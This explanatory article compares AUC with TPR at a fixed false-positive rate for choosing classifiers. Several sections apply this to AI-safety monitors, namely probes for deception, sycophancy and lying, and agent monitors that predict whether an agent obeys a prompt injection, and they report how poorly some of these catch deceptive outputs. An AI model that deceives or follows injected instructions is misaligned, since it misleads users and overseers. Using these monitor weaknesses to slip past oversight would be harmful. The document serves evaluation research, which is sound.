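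On new examples that resembled the training data, most probes had AUCs above 0.94. The deception probes did much worse on different kinds of examples. On two such test sets combined, their AUCs ranged from 0.571 to 0.722, and at an FPR of 1% they caught between 1.8% and 7.5% of the deceptive answers. Flagging 1% of answers at random would catch about 1%. If 100 of 10,000 answers were deceptive, the best of these probes would catch seven or eight and raise 99 false alarms. This is poor detection, but an AUC near 0.7 already suggests a weak probe.

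The probes for high stakes show reversals. The test set consists of 2,984 real conversations between people and an AI assistant.

| Probe | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, average over words | 0.774 | 5.1% |
| Logistic regression, learned weights on words | 0.755 | 7.3% |
| Difference of averages, average over words | 0.737 | 2.3% |
| Difference of averages, last word only | 0.687 | 2.5% |
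| Logistic regression, last word only | 0.686 | 5.5% |

At an FPR of 1%, the probe with the highest AUC catches fewer high-stakes conversations than the probe with the second-highest. The third probe's AUC is 0.05 higher than the fifth's, and the 95% confidence intervals for their AUCs don't overlap, but the third catches less than half as many high-stakes conversations as the fifth. None of the five probes would be much use at this FPR. Bajwa and Poesio give no confidence intervals for the TPRs, and each threshold depends on the 15 or so highest-scoring low-stakes conversations, so a few unusual conversations could change the TPRs considerably.

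For sycophancy, AUC ranks the best probe first but understates its advantage. On a test set of arithmetic questions, the top two probes have AUCs of 0.879 and 0.861, but at an FPR of 1% they catch 20% and 5% of the sycophantic replies, respectively. A team that saw only the AUCs might choose the second probe because it was slightly more convenient, and would then catch only a quarter as many sycophantic replies at that FPR.

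Bajwa and Poesio chose AUC as their main metric because ranking is what matters for monitoring, and because no single threshold means the same thing for every probe. The second reason is a sound objection to accuracy at a fixed threshold, but it doesn't apply to TPR at a fixed FPR, which they report in an appendix, because that metric sets a separate threshold for each probe.

### High AUC and poor detection in monitors for AI agents

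Monitors that read activations may also be used on AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tests whether such monitors still work when the threshold must be fixed in advance. Gao sets each threshold on separate calibration data, with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate will stay within a limit of 5% or 10%, and then applies it to test data.

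In one test, a monitor that combined activations with features of the text had an AUC of 0.957 at recognising high-stakes requests. With a threshold meant to keep the FPR within 5%, it caught 64% of them, but its FPR on the test data was only 0.66%. A TPR of 64% is fairly good at that FPR, since a model with the same AUC and normally distributed scores with equal spread in both classes would catch 48%. The low detection rate is partly the result of a very cautious threshold. The calibration data had only 69 ordinary requests, so the rule set the threshold at the highest of their scores.

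Differences in actual FPR can also create false reversals. In the same test, an activation-only monitor had an AUC of 0.945, and a text-only monitor had 0.940. With thresholds set for the 10% budget, the text monitor caught slightly more, 67% compared with 65%, but its actual FPR was 5.0%, while the activation monitor's was 2.0%. The activation monitor might well have caught more at the same FPR.

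Gao's clearest reversal comes from an activation monitor that predicts whether a small language model will refuse a request. He retrained the monitor to maximise partial AUC, the area under the ROC curve at false positive rates up to 10%.

| Training objective | AUC | TPR with the 10% budget | Actual FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.934 | 77.8% | 8.7% |
| FPRs up to 10% only | 0.918 | 81.1% | 6.7% |

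The retrained monitor has the lower AUC, but it catches more refusals and raises fewer false alarms, so a difference in FPR can't explain the extra catches. The percentages work out to about 16 more refusals caught out of roughly 490, and about 10 fewer false alarms.

Gao calls the experiment exploratory because he had seen the test results before running it. In a second version, aimed at the 5% budget, TPR fell from 71.9% to 57.4%. Training for the right region can therefore produce a better monitor with a worse AUC, but not reliably.

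### Repeated attempts and thresholds that don't transfer

Gao's results for prompt injections against agents need more careful reading, because the AUC is calculated over individual attempts while detections are counted by task. In this test, an agent reads a tool's output that contains an injected instruction, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will follow it. The agent attempts each task ten times. One monitor, which averages activations over the whole request, has an AUC of 0.922. Yet with the threshold for the 5% budget, it detects none of the 38 tasks in which the agent followed the injection at least once, and with the threshold for the 10% budget, it detects four.

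A second monitor, which uses only the activation at the end of the request, has an AUC of 0.803 and detects 20 of the 38 tasks with the 10% budget. Comparing these results with the first monitor's isn't fair, because the first monitor's AUC of 0.922 is for single attempts and the second's is for whole tasks. The second monitor also raised a false alarm on 14 of the 75 tasks that had at least one safe attempt, while the first raised none. The results show that a monitor can rank attempts well and still be useless at a given threshold, but they don't show that the second monitor is better at the same FPR.

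The difference between attempts and tasks matters because false alarms add up. If a monitor flags a share *p* of safe attempts and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* safe attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If *p*, the FPR for each attempt, is 5% and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% over five attempts, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. Keeping that chance at 5% over ten attempts would require an FPR of about 0.5% for each attempt. A team that can tolerate false alarms on 5% of its tasks may therefore need a monitor that works at a far lower FPR, where a high AUC guarantees little. The chance also changes if attempts aren't independent. Over ten attempts, it stays at 5% if a harmless feature of the task triggers the alarm on every attempt or on none, and reaches 50% if no task ever triggers more than one false alarm. An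 AUC for single attempts doesn't measure this dependence.

Even a threshold set for whole tasks may produce more false alarms than planned. With 100 calibration tasks, Gao's rule for the 10% false-alarm budget placed the threshold at the fifth-highest safe score. On the test tasks, the false-alarm rate was 18.7% for the activation monitor and 20.0% for the monitors that used text, about twice the budget. If the calibration and test tasks had come from the same distribution, the chance of the activation monitor exceeding its threshold on 14 or more of the 75 tasks would have been only about 0.2%, so the two sets probably differed in some way that affected the scores.

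The number of tasks limits the conclusions these results support. Before the test, Gao had set a minimum of 40 tasks with an unsafe attempt, but there were only 38. He also points out that ten attempts per task is a stress test, not a model of an agent that tries once. With one attempt per task and new thresholds, the text monitor detected 9 of 14 unsafe tasks at the 10% budget, with an FPR of 8.8%.

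In a fourth test, with an agent that uses a web browser, the activation monitor had an AUC of 0.874 but no usable threshold. To be 95% confident that the FPR is below 5%, Gao's method needs at least 59 independent safe tasks, because if a threshold would flag 5% of safe tasks, there is just under a 5% chance that all 59 would stay below it. An FPR budget of 10% needs 29 tasks. Only 23 were available, so the monitor was switched off under both budgets, and its FPR was zero because it raised no alarms.

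### How often the AUC picks the wrong model

The flight delays, the simulated sepsis alerts and Gao's retrained monitor show that a classifier with a higher AUC can perform worse at the threshold a team would use, but not how often this happens. The flight-delay comparison is one pair out of hundreds of programs, the sepsis study compares two models in one hospital system, and Gao says that his tests are not a random sample of tasks and don't estimate how often monitors fail. Researchers warning about AUC also have a reason to feature examples where it misleads.

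Two of the studies report enough results for a rough count of disagreements. Akinrele and Gowda tested four single-method detectors (TF-IDF, sentence embeddings, RoBERTa and DeBERTa) on four test sets, which gives 24 pairwise comparisons. In 23 of them, the detector with the higher average AUC also has the higher average TPR at an FPR of 1%. The exception is the fragile reversal between TF-IDF and DeBERTa.

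The two metrics disagree more often for the five probes that Bajwa and Poesio trained for each property. On examples unlike the training data, they rank the probes differently in 8 of 30 comparisons, including 5 of the 10 for high-stakes conversations. On examples like the training data, they disagree in 2 of the 20 comparisons for which the paper gives a TPR, and in both cases the probes' AUCs differ by 0.002 or less.

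AUC may agree with TPR much more often for the injection detectors because they work in different ways and usually have AUCs that are further apart, while the probes are variations on one method and often have similar AUCs. Some of the disagreements between probes are tiny, such as a TPR of 5.0% against 5.2%, and could easily be due to chance. The 74 comparisons also reuse the same models and test sets, so they are not independent. To estimate how often choosing by AUC leads to the wrong model in practice, researchers would need a broad sample of real choices between models, with each team's costs and limits recorded before testing.

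## Sampling error and the case for selecting by AUC

Some of the reversals measured in 2026 depend on very few cases. An FPR of 1% meant three harmless prompts in one test and about 15 conversations in another. The strongest argument for selecting by AUC is that it uses the rank of every case, so it varies less from sample to sample than a rate at one threshold. On a small validation set, the AUC may therefore lead to the better model more often than the noisier rate does, even though it measures slightly the wrong thing.

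### Standard errors of the AUC and the TPR

The standard error of a measurement is the typical distance between the measured value and the one that unlimited data would give. For an AUC of θ measured on n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, Hanley and McNeil give it as

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta) + (n_+ - 1)(Q_1 - \theta^2) + (n_- - 1)(Q_2 - \theta^2)}{n_+ n_-}}$$

Here Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both outscore the same random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive outscores two random negatives. The formula includes these terms because pairs that share a case are not independent. With 100 positives and 100 negatives, there are 10,000 pairs. If they were independent, an AUC of 0.85 would have a standard error of 0.004. A common approximation sets Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ), which gives a standard error of 0.028 for the same example.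 For the 109 CT scans described earlier, with an AUC of 0.893, Hanley and McNeil calculate a standard error of 0.032, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.96.

At a fixed threshold, a TPR depends only on the positives. With 100 positives, a TPR of 0.60 has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 0.049, nearly twice that of the AUC.

If the team wants the TPR at a particular FPR, it also has to estimate the threshold from the negatives, which adds error. The equal-spread model from earlier has an AUC of 0.898 and a TPR of 0.70 at an FPR of 10%. With 100 negatives, the FPR at a given threshold has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The ROC curve has a slope of about 2 at that point, so the 3-point error in the FPR adds an error of about 6 points to the TPR. Combined with the error from the positives, this gives the TPR a standard error of 0.075, compared with 0.021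 for the AUC.

Which measure is better for choosing a model depends on the size of the gap between two models relative to the gap's standard error. These figures aren't enough to decide, because the gap also differs between measures. The table shows how often selecting by each measure would give the model with the higher true TPR at the team's FPR limit, with 100 positives and 100 negatives. The calculation assumes that the two models' errors are unrelated within each class.

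| Models compared | FPR limit | Choosing by AUC | Choosing by TPR at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal-spread models, AUCs 0.898 and 0.871 | 10% | 80% | 75% |
| Models A and B | 1% | 11% | 98% |

In the first row, one curve dominates the other, so the AUC ranks the models correctly apart from noise. A team that chose by TPR would need about 60% more cases to do as well. At an FPR of 1%, it would need about five and a half times as many cases as with the AUC, because the curve is much steeper there and errors in the threshold matter more. Most of that disadvantage comes from estimating the threshold from a limited number of negatives. A fraud team usually has few confirmed frauds but millions of honest payments, so it can set the threshold almost exactly. It would then need only about 30% more frauds to do as well with the TPR at an FPR of 1% as with the AUC.

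In the second row, the curves cross and the wrong model, A, has the higher AUC. More data makes choosing the wrong model by AUC more likely. With 1,000 cases of each class, it would happen almost every time.

### Comparing two models on the same cases

The calculation above treats the models' errors as unrelated, but two models tested on the same cases usually find the same cases hard. If a validation set happens to contain many easy tumours, both models' results go up together, and the difference between them changes much less than either result. For two AUCs whose estimates have a correlation of *r*, the standard error of the difference is

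$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_1\text{SE}_2}$$

Hanley and McNeil introduced this correction for ROC areas in *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983). Suppose two models have AUCs of 0.85 and 0.80 on 100 positives and 100 negatives. If each AUC came from a different set of patients, the difference of 0.05 would have a standard error of 0.042. If both came from the same patients, with a correlation of 0.6 between the AUCs, the standard error would be 0.027. Separate sets of patients would have to be about two and a half times as large to match that. The statistics program MedCalc offers this method and a later one by DeLong and colleagues, which does not assume normally distributed scores.

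Pairing also makes comparisons of TPR more precise. Suppose two models catch 60 and 50 of the same 100 positives, with 20 caught only by the first and 10 only by the second. Only the 30 positives on which the models disagree contribute to the difference in TPR. With the thresholds fixed, that difference of 0.10 has a standard error of 0.054, compared with 0.070 for separate samples. McNeil and Hanley (1984) show how to calculate confidence limits for the TPR at a fixed FPR, including for several curves from the same patients. A team therefore doesn't need the AUC to make a valid statistical comparison.

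### How many negatives a false positive ceiling needs

A strict FPR ceiling also requires a minimum number of negatives, like the 59 safe tasks that Gao needed for a 5% ceiling. If a team sets its threshold at the highest score among *n* negatives that it kept out of training, the true FPR exceeds the ceiling *a* with probability (1 − *a*)ⁿ. To keep that probability at or below *d*, the team needs

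$$n \ge \frac{\log d}{\log(1-a)}$$

| FPR ceiling | Negatives needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The formula comes from work on classification under the Neyman-Pearson criterion described earlier. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, turned it into a procedure that works with any classifier that gives scores. (For a 10% ceiling and 95% confidence, the paper states a minimum of 45, but its formula gives 29.)

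They simulated the obvious method, picking the lowest threshold with a measured FPR of at most 5%, on 1,000 datasets, each with 1,000 cases, about half of them negative. The true FPR was above 5% for about half of these thresholds, and cross-validation did no better, because an estimate that is right on average will be too low about half the time.

The remedy is a stricter threshold. When there are more than the minimum number of negatives, some can score above the threshold, and the rule from Tong and colleagues gives how many. With 500 negatives and a 5% ceiling, it allows 16 instead of 25. This makes it 95% certain that the classifier meets the ceiling, but in their simulated data it would lower the TPR from about 64% to about 57%.

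The same formula applies to a ceiling on the miss rate, with positives in place of negatives. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, mention a dataset of 181 lung cancer patients, only 31 of whom have mesothelioma, the rarer type. To be 95% sure of missing at most 5% of mesotheliomas, one would need 59 mesothelioma patients for setting the threshold alone. The paper offers a method that avoids this minimum by assuming normally distributed data, but its guarantee depends on that assumption.

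With 50 negatives, a team can estimate an AUC fairly well, but it can't show that any threshold keeps the FPR below 5%. Even if it selects by AUC, it needs more negatives before it deploys either model under that limit, and it can use them to compare the models at that limit too.

Such a comparison is conclusive for some pairs of models but not for others. Tong, Feng and Li draw confidence bands around the TPR at each FPR limit. In one simulation with 1,000 cases, they compare two methods whose score distributions imply AUCs of 0.76 and at most 0.65. The bands show that the method with the lower AUC is better at FPR limits below 5%. On gene data from 498 patients with neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, the bands for logistic regression and random forests overlap at every limit, so the data can't show which is better at any of them.

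### Rosset's case for AUC

If a steadier measure helps, choosing by AUC might pick the more accurate model more often than choosing by accuracy. Rosset (1998) tested this with simulated data in *Ranking*. He used the sum of the positives' ranks, which orders models on a given test set exactly as AUC does.

He trained 20 pairs of models, each on 1,000 cases, and compared each pair on 100 test sets of 100 cases. One comparison used naive Bayes classifiers, where the better model had both useful variables and the worse had only one. The other used nearest-neighbour classifiers, which average the labels of the most similar training cases. The better model used 50 neighbours and the worse used 10.

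| Models | Average error rates | Better model chosen by error rate | Better model chosen by rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 27.5% and 33.5% | 90.1% | 98.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 26.5% and 28.5% | 69.7% | 92.6% |

Part of the gap comes from ties, because the table counts only outright wins and two models can easily make the same number of errors on 100 cases. If the difference in errors is roughly normally distributed, the models tied on about a tenth of the nearest-neighbour test sets. Breaking those ties at random would raise the error rate's success to about 75%, still far below 92.6%.

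Rosset explains the result by counting comparisons. The error rate is based on *n* decisions, while the rank sum is based on the order of up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the rank sum varies less between samples. But the error rate is right on average, and the rank sum may not be, because a model can order pairs well and still put many cases on the wrong side of its threshold. Rosset expected this to be uncommon with ordinary algorithms. In *Model Selection via the AUC* (2004), he again concluded that the AUC can be preferable even when the goal is a low future error rate, and described the choice as a trade-off between sampling variation and systematic error.

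In *AUC* (2003), Ling, Huang and Zhang made a related argument. They listed every possible ranking of small balanced test sets and compared the rankings in pairs. With eight positives and eight negatives, pairs with equal accuracy but different AUCs were 19 times as common as pairs with equal AUCs but different accuracy. When both measures differed, the ranking with the higher AUC also had the higher accuracy 93.5% of the time. This confirms that the AUC makes finer distinctions, but not that those distinctions predict which model will be more accurate on new data. The calculation also treats every ranking as equally likely, although real models produce good rankings far more often than bad ones.

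### The replication with significance tests

In 2008, Huang, Ling and colleagues challenged Rosset's conclusion in *Proper Model Selection with Significance Test*, although three of them had written the 2003 paper. They used five public datasets and three algorithms (decision trees, nearest neighbours and naive Bayes), with two versions of each algorithm to choose between, which gave 15 cases.

They first repeated Rosset's 2004 design. They trained on 10% of the data, split the rest into 100 subsets, and defined the better model as the one with the higher average accuracy over all the subsets. They then counted the subsets on which that model had the higher accuracy, and those on which it had the higher AUC. The count was higher for accuracy in 10 cases, higher for AUC in four, and tied in one. The four cases where AUC did better included both algorithms on the dataset Rosset had used.

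Huang and colleagues then added significance tests. They called one model better only if a paired t-test over the subsets found a difference, and otherwise called the two equal. They counted a measure as correct if comparing the models by it gave the same result (better, worse or equal) as comparing them by accuracy on the test data. They repeated the procedure 100 times for each case.

| Design | Average success of accuracy | Average success of AUC | Cases where accuracy won or tied | Cases where AUC was right less than half the time |
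|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single subsets, no test | 0.73 | 0.69 | 11 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Averages over 100 subsets, t-test | 0.96 | 0.46 | 15 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Separate validation data, t-test | 0.85 | 0.52 | 15 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

They concluded that people should always select by the metric they want the model to do well on. The second row is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the design nearly guarantees it. The team split the same test data into new subsets for the selection step, and average accuracy over equal subsets is the same however one splits the data. The average accuracy used for selection therefore had to match the average accuracy it was meant to predict, and only the estimated noise could change the result.

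The third row avoids this problem by using separate validation data, but that data was 45% of each dataset, or about 2,500 cases in the smallest and 13,600 in the largest. Averaging over 50 subsets of it removes most of the small-sample noise that Rosset's argument depends on. With thousands of cases, accuracy is reliable, and any mismatch between AUC and accuracy remains. The result is good evidence against using AUC in place of accuracy when validation data is plentiful, but it is weak evidence about validation sets of 100 cases.

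The scoring also works against the AUC. In one case the paper analyses in detail, two decision trees had no real difference in accuracy in 65 of 100 runs. If the AUC favoured either tree in those runs, that counted as an error, although choosing either would have done no harm. In the other 35 runs, accuracy on the validation data picked the better tree 28 times and never picked the worse one. The AUC picked the better tree 17 times, the worse one five times and neither in the remaining 13. Accuracy still did better, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures.

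The first row is the most informative for the dispute about noise because it keeps the small samples, which had only about 50 cases each on one dataset. The averages of 0.73 and 0.69 are close, and the results vary widely from case to case, so neither Rosset's finding nor its opposite holds in general. Even this comparison slightly favours accuracy, because each subset is also part of the data that defined the better model.

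In some cases the mismatch is so large that noise hardly matters. On a dataset of page layouts, accuracy always favoured one nearest-neighbour model, and the AUC never did once the researchers averaged over subsets. This is probably because one model averaged 5 neighbours and the other 50, with only about 55 positive training cases. Few cases would have a majority of positives among their 50 nearest neighbours, so a threshold of 0.5 would miss many positives even if the scores ranked cases well. If this explanation is right, lowering the threshold would help more than switching models.

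### Evidence since the dispute

The best test would select models on a small validation set and judge them on a larger, separate test set. Wu, Flach and Ferri did this in *An Improved Model Selection Heuristic for AUC* (2007), judging the selected models by their AUC on the test set. They chose among ten models at a time, using validation sets of about 27 to 100 cases, and averaged the results over 2,000 repetitions.

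Their results support Rosset's principle but not his choice of metric. Across 11 datasets and three algorithms, selecting by the Brier score led to a higher test AUC than selecting by the AUC itself in 25 of 33 comparisons. Most differences were below half a percentage point, but a few exceeded two points. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues with thousands of validation cases, the AUC was better for selecting a classifier with a high AUC, with a success rate of 0.87 compared with 0.80 for the square root of the Brier score. Replacing the target metric with a less variable one can therefore help when data is scarce and hurt when it is plentiful, and the AUC isn't always the least variable option.

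Wu and colleagues trace the problem to small differences in scores. Suppose one model gives three positives scores of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.6, and three negatives 0.5, 0.4 and 0. Its AUC is 1, but lowering the positives' scores by 0.25 would reduce it to 6/9. Another model has an AUC of 8/9, which the same change would not affect. Wu and colleagues propose a version of the AUC that weights each correctly ordered pair by the gap between its scores, and this version did better than the ordinary AUC on most datasets. *An Empirical Evaluation of Ranking Measures With Respect to Robustness to Noise* (Berrar, 2014) later compared five measures, including this one and the H-measure, and found the ordinary AUC the most robust overall. Neither paper tests the TPR at a low FPR, so they don't show whether the AUC is a good substitute for it.

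The most extensive recent evidence comes from survival models, which predict when an event such as death will happen. Their usual metric is the concordance index, which extends the AUC's comparison of pairs to event times. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (Dening, Kavak and colleagues, 2026) tuned ten methods on 49 datasets, using three selection metrics for each. Selecting by a Brier-type score instead of the concordance index changed the concordance index on test data by less than 0.01 for every method in the comparison, and greatly improved the predicted probabilities of several complex models.

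When the goal was to predict the time of the event, models selected by the concordance index or the Brier-type score had a smaller time error than a simple baseline in only about half of cases. When Dening and colleagues selected by time error itself, the figure rose to 72%, even though that metric was the noisiest of the three. These models are not binary classifiers, but the result matches the calculation for A and B, where selecting by a noisy measure of the relevant quantity works better than selecting by a steadier measure of something else.

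### Measuring whether information is present

Researchers have a different reason to use AUC when they want to know whether a model has any useful information, rather than which model to deploy. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) studied whether a language model's internal activations reveal that it is lying. They trained several kinds of probes on activations from different depths of the model and used AUC as the main metric to measure how well the activations separate lies from honest answers. They acknowledge that a deployed lie detector would need a strict FPR limit, since false alarms penalise honest answers, and leave that to later work.

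One of their tests shows why a default threshold would have misled them. In this test, the language model answers multiple-choice questions about dangerous topics, giving answers it has elsewhere shown it believes are wrong. Two probes of the same activations had nearly equal AUCs, 0.64 and 0.62, but at the default threshold of 0.5, one caught 96% of the lies and the other caught none. The difference comes largely from the scale of the scores, which doesn't depend on how much information the activations contain.

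In another test, the model falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous. Most probes caught at most 1% of these lies at the default threshold, even though the activations held information that could separate lies from honest answers. The probes' AUCs showed this, because they were between 0.12 and 0.19, far below the 0.5 of an uninformative score. The probes were ranking lies below honest answers, so reversing their scores would have given AUCs above 0.8. A probe trained on part of the same test data confirmed that the information was there, reaching about 0.95.

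The AUC is well suited to this question, but it can miss information. If lies had both the highest and the lowest scores, with honest answers in between, the AUC could be 0.5 even though the scores separated the classes perfectly. A higher AUC also doesn't show which probe would make the better detector. Moustafa and colleagues could have reported the TPR at a 1% FPR as well, since, like the AUC, it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

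Researchers also defend the AUC for cases where nobody knows the operating condition. *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024) accepts that selecting by AUC needs care when one threshold matters. It argues that some methods for reducing bias adjust thresholds after training, so developers need a model that performs well over a range of thresholds. It recommends either the AUC or the partial AUC for selecting such a model, and the partial AUC is the safer choice if the range is known.

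*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) defends the AUC because its rankings are stable. The paper ranked six models on 156 datasets with different prevalences, and the AUC's rankings varied least, largely because the AUC doesn't depend on prevalence. But which model is better can depend on prevalence, as it does for A and B at a cost ratio of 20, so a ranking that never changes will sometimes be wrong.

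Even when the goal is unclear, other metrics may be better than AUC. Huang and colleagues also tested which single metric best predicted the average of five: accuracy, AUC, F1, log loss and the square root of the Brier score. On separate validation data, log loss had a success rate of 0.82, compared with 0.72 for AUC. The comparison favours log loss somewhat, because two of the five metrics measure the quality of predicted probabilities.

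### Threshold shift and the best of many models

Selecting at an operating point can fail even with a large validation set, because a threshold chosen on one population may give a different FPR on another. Suppose the negatives' scores are normally distributed and the threshold gives an FPR of 1%. If a new type of customer or a change in equipment raises all scores by half a standard deviation, the FPR rises to 3.4%. The relative increase is larger at stricter thresholds. The same shift roughly doubles an FPR of 10% but multiplies one of 0.1% by almost five.

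The Neyman-Pearson guarantee assumes that the negatives used to set the threshold come from the same distribution as those in deployment, so it doesn't cover a shift between them. The confidence bands for ROC curves in *ROC Confidence Bands* (Macskassy, Provost and Rosset, 2005) have the same limitation. In one measured example of such a shift, Gao's monitors raised about twice as many false alarms as planned.

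Selecting by AUC doesn't protect a team from threshold shift. If the scores of both classes rise by the same amount, the AUC stays the same while the FPR more than triples. *Schroedinger's Threshold* (2024) found a related problem in models that check whether generated text is faithful to its source. The best model by AUC was not the best by expected accuracy in a simulated application. The scores of models that ranked better by accuracy than by AUC had an average variance of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for those that ranked worse. This suggests that finding a good threshold may be easier for some models than for others, a difference that AUC doesn't measure.

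Threshold shift is still a reason not to rely on a single point on the ROC curve. If a team aims for an FPR of 1% but could end up anywhere between 0.5% and 4%, a small lead in TPR at exactly 1% is weak evidence for choosing a classifier. B leads A across that whole range, because it has the higher TPR at every FPR up to about 14.5%.

Choosing the model with the highest measured score adds a further error, because that score tends to overstate the model's true performance. Suppose ten models all have a true TPR of 0.60, and a team measures each on 100 positives with independent errors. The highest measured TPR will average about 0.68, and with 100 models it will average about 0.72. AUC is also overstated, but by less. If ten models all have a true AUC of 0.85, the highest measured AUC will average about 0.89. Testing the models on the same cases makes their errors correlated, which reduces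 the overstatement. Measuring the chosen model again on fresh cases removes it, but can't recover a better model that the team rejected because of noise.

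## How to select a model for stated operating conditions

A team that knows its costs, FPR ceiling or review capacity can compare models under that condition. Many teams know only a range, such as a cost ratio between 10 and 50, and others expect their conditions to keep changing. Both need a method that compares models across several conditions, and the available methods make different assumptions about which conditions matter and how much.

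### When the team knows its condition

If the prevalence and cost ratio are known, the best model is the one with the lowest total cost at its own best threshold. If there is an FPR ceiling, it is the one with the highest TPR at that ceiling. If review capacity is fixed, it is the one with the most positives on a full review list.

In the last case, the team doesn't need a cost ratio. Suppose staff will review *K* cases, *P* cases are positive and a model puts TP of them on the list. If a miss costs *r* times as much as a false alarm, the total cost in false alarms is

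$$r(P-\text{TP}) + (K-\text{TP}) = rP + K - (r+1)\,\text{TP}$$

Only TP differs between models, so the model that finds the most positives has the lowest cost at every *r*. Flores and colleagues point out that cost, precision and TPR therefore rank models identically on a list of fixed length. Managers who disagree about whether a missed fraud is 20 or 200 times as bad as a false alarm would still choose the same model. This holds if staff fill every place on the list, even when the last few reviews aren't worth their cost.

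Any comparison of costs should include flagging nothing and flagging everything. *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (Camacho, 2025) simulates a classifier on ten test sets of 1,000 cases each, with 1% of the cases positive. The classifier makes 112 to 135 errors per set, while flagging nothing would produce about 10 errors. If a miss counts 100 times as much as a false alarm, the classifier does better than flagging nothing, and lowering its threshold improves it further.

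In the same simulation, the classifier's AUC ranges from 0.77 to 0.89, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 when 30% of the cases are positive. Camacho concludes that the AUC is unstable for very unbalanced data. The more likely cause is that each test set has only about ten positives, which would make any measure of missed cases unstable. For example, a TPR of 0.60 measured on ten positives has a standard error of 0.15.

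The team should set thresholds on one part of its data and compare the models on another, since a threshold usually looks better on the cases used to set it. Camacho adds that the test data should imitate the way people will use the model. If the process changes over time, the gap between training and test data should match how long the model will run without an update. A fraud team that retrains every six months would test on payments made six months after its training data ends.

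The comparison also needs a confidence interval for the difference in cost, which Drummond and Holte get by resampling. They count the test cases for each combination of true class and the two models' predictions, draw new samples from those counts with the number of cases in each class fixed, and recalculate the cost difference for each sample. The middle 90% of these differences is a 90% confidence interval. In one of their examples, the intervals for the two models' costs overlap under every operating condition, but the interval for the difference always excludes zero because the models make many of the same errors.

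The closer a team's operating condition is to the break-even point between two models, the more test data it needs to choose between them. Suppose a team tests models A and B on 100 positives and 1,000 negatives, knows that prevalence will be 1%, and assumes the two models' errors are independent within each class. At a cost ratio of 20, A does best by flagging nothing, and B saves 110,100 per 1,000,000 cases compared with that. The 95% interval runs from about 90,000 to 130,000, so B is clearly better. At a ratio of 50, B saves 38,100, but the interval runs from about −24,000 to 100,000, so the same test data don't settle which model is better.

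### Partial AUC

A team may know only that its FPR will lie within some range. The partial AUC, which McClish introduced in 1989, is the area under the part of the ROC curve between two FPRs, *a*₁ and *a*₂. Dividing it by the width of the range gives the average TPR within it:

$$\text{average TPR} = \frac{1}{a_2-a_1}\int_{a_1}^{a_2} \text{TPR}\; d(\text{FPR})$$

When the range starts at zero, this average, like the full AUC, is the probability that a random positive outscores a random negative, but the negative is drawn only from the highest-scoring part of the negatives. In the seven-case set, the range from 0 to 0.25 covers only the negative at 0.7. Two of the three positives outscore it, so the average TPR is 0.67.

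A second normalisation sets the diagonal to 0.5 and perfect separation to 1, so that the result looks like an ordinary AUC. The Python library scikit-learn reports this version. For a range from 0 to *a*, the diagonal has an area of *a*²/2 and a perfect curve has an area of *a*, which gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\text{partial AUC}-a^2/2}{a-a^2/2}\right)$$

The table applies both versions to models A and B.

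| FPR range | Model | Partial AUC | Average TPR | Rescaled to 0.5–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | A | 0.0225 | 0.225 | 0.592 |
| 0 to 0.10 | B | 0.0586 | 0.586 | 0.782 |
| 0 to 0.50 | A | 0.366 | 0.731 | 0.821 |
| 0 to 0.50 | B | 0.346 | 0.691 | 0.794 |

The ranking depends on the choice of range, but neither normalisation changes it within a given range. When the range starts at an FPR of zero, B leads until the upper end reaches about 0.37, because its large lead at the lowest FPRs outweighs A's higher TPR at every FPR above 0.1455. A team that expects to run at an FPR between 0.20 and 0.35 should therefore start the range at 0.20. Across that interval, A's average TPR is about 0.91 and B's is about 0.71, but a range from zero to 0.35 would select B.

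Partial AUC is also a poor substitute for the TPR at a fixed FPR ceiling. B's average TPR is 0.30 over FPRs from 0 to 0.01, but a team with a 1% ceiling would run B at the ceiling and catch 60% of the positives. Averaging makes sense when the FPR is uncertain.

Flores and colleagues object that nobody has explained why a decision-maker should care about a range of FPRs, or weight the FPRs in it equally. The objection is strong when the costs are uncertain, because two models facing the same costs usually run at different FPRs. At a cost ratio of 62.7 and 1% prevalence, A should run at an FPR of 0.20 and B at 0.01, so no single range of FPRs represents that condition for both. The objection is weaker when a regulator or manager has not yet set an FPR ceiling, because the same ceiling will apply to every model.

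A two-way version adds a minimum TPR. It measures the share of a rectangle in the top left of the ROC plot that lies under the curve. Thorat and Caines (2025) use it in *DACTYL* to evaluate detectors of AI-written text, with an FPR of at most 5% and a TPR of at least 50%. These limits restrict the pairs to the 5% of human texts that look most like AI writing and the half of the AI texts that look least like it. These are four of the nine existing detectors they tested, with scores out of 100 averaged over six kinds of text.

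| Detector | AUC | Two-way partial AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 95.99 | 76.31 |
| Fakespot | 94.45 | 61.12 |
| Binoculars | 93.0 | 50.72 |
| Desklib | 91.03 | 66.09 |

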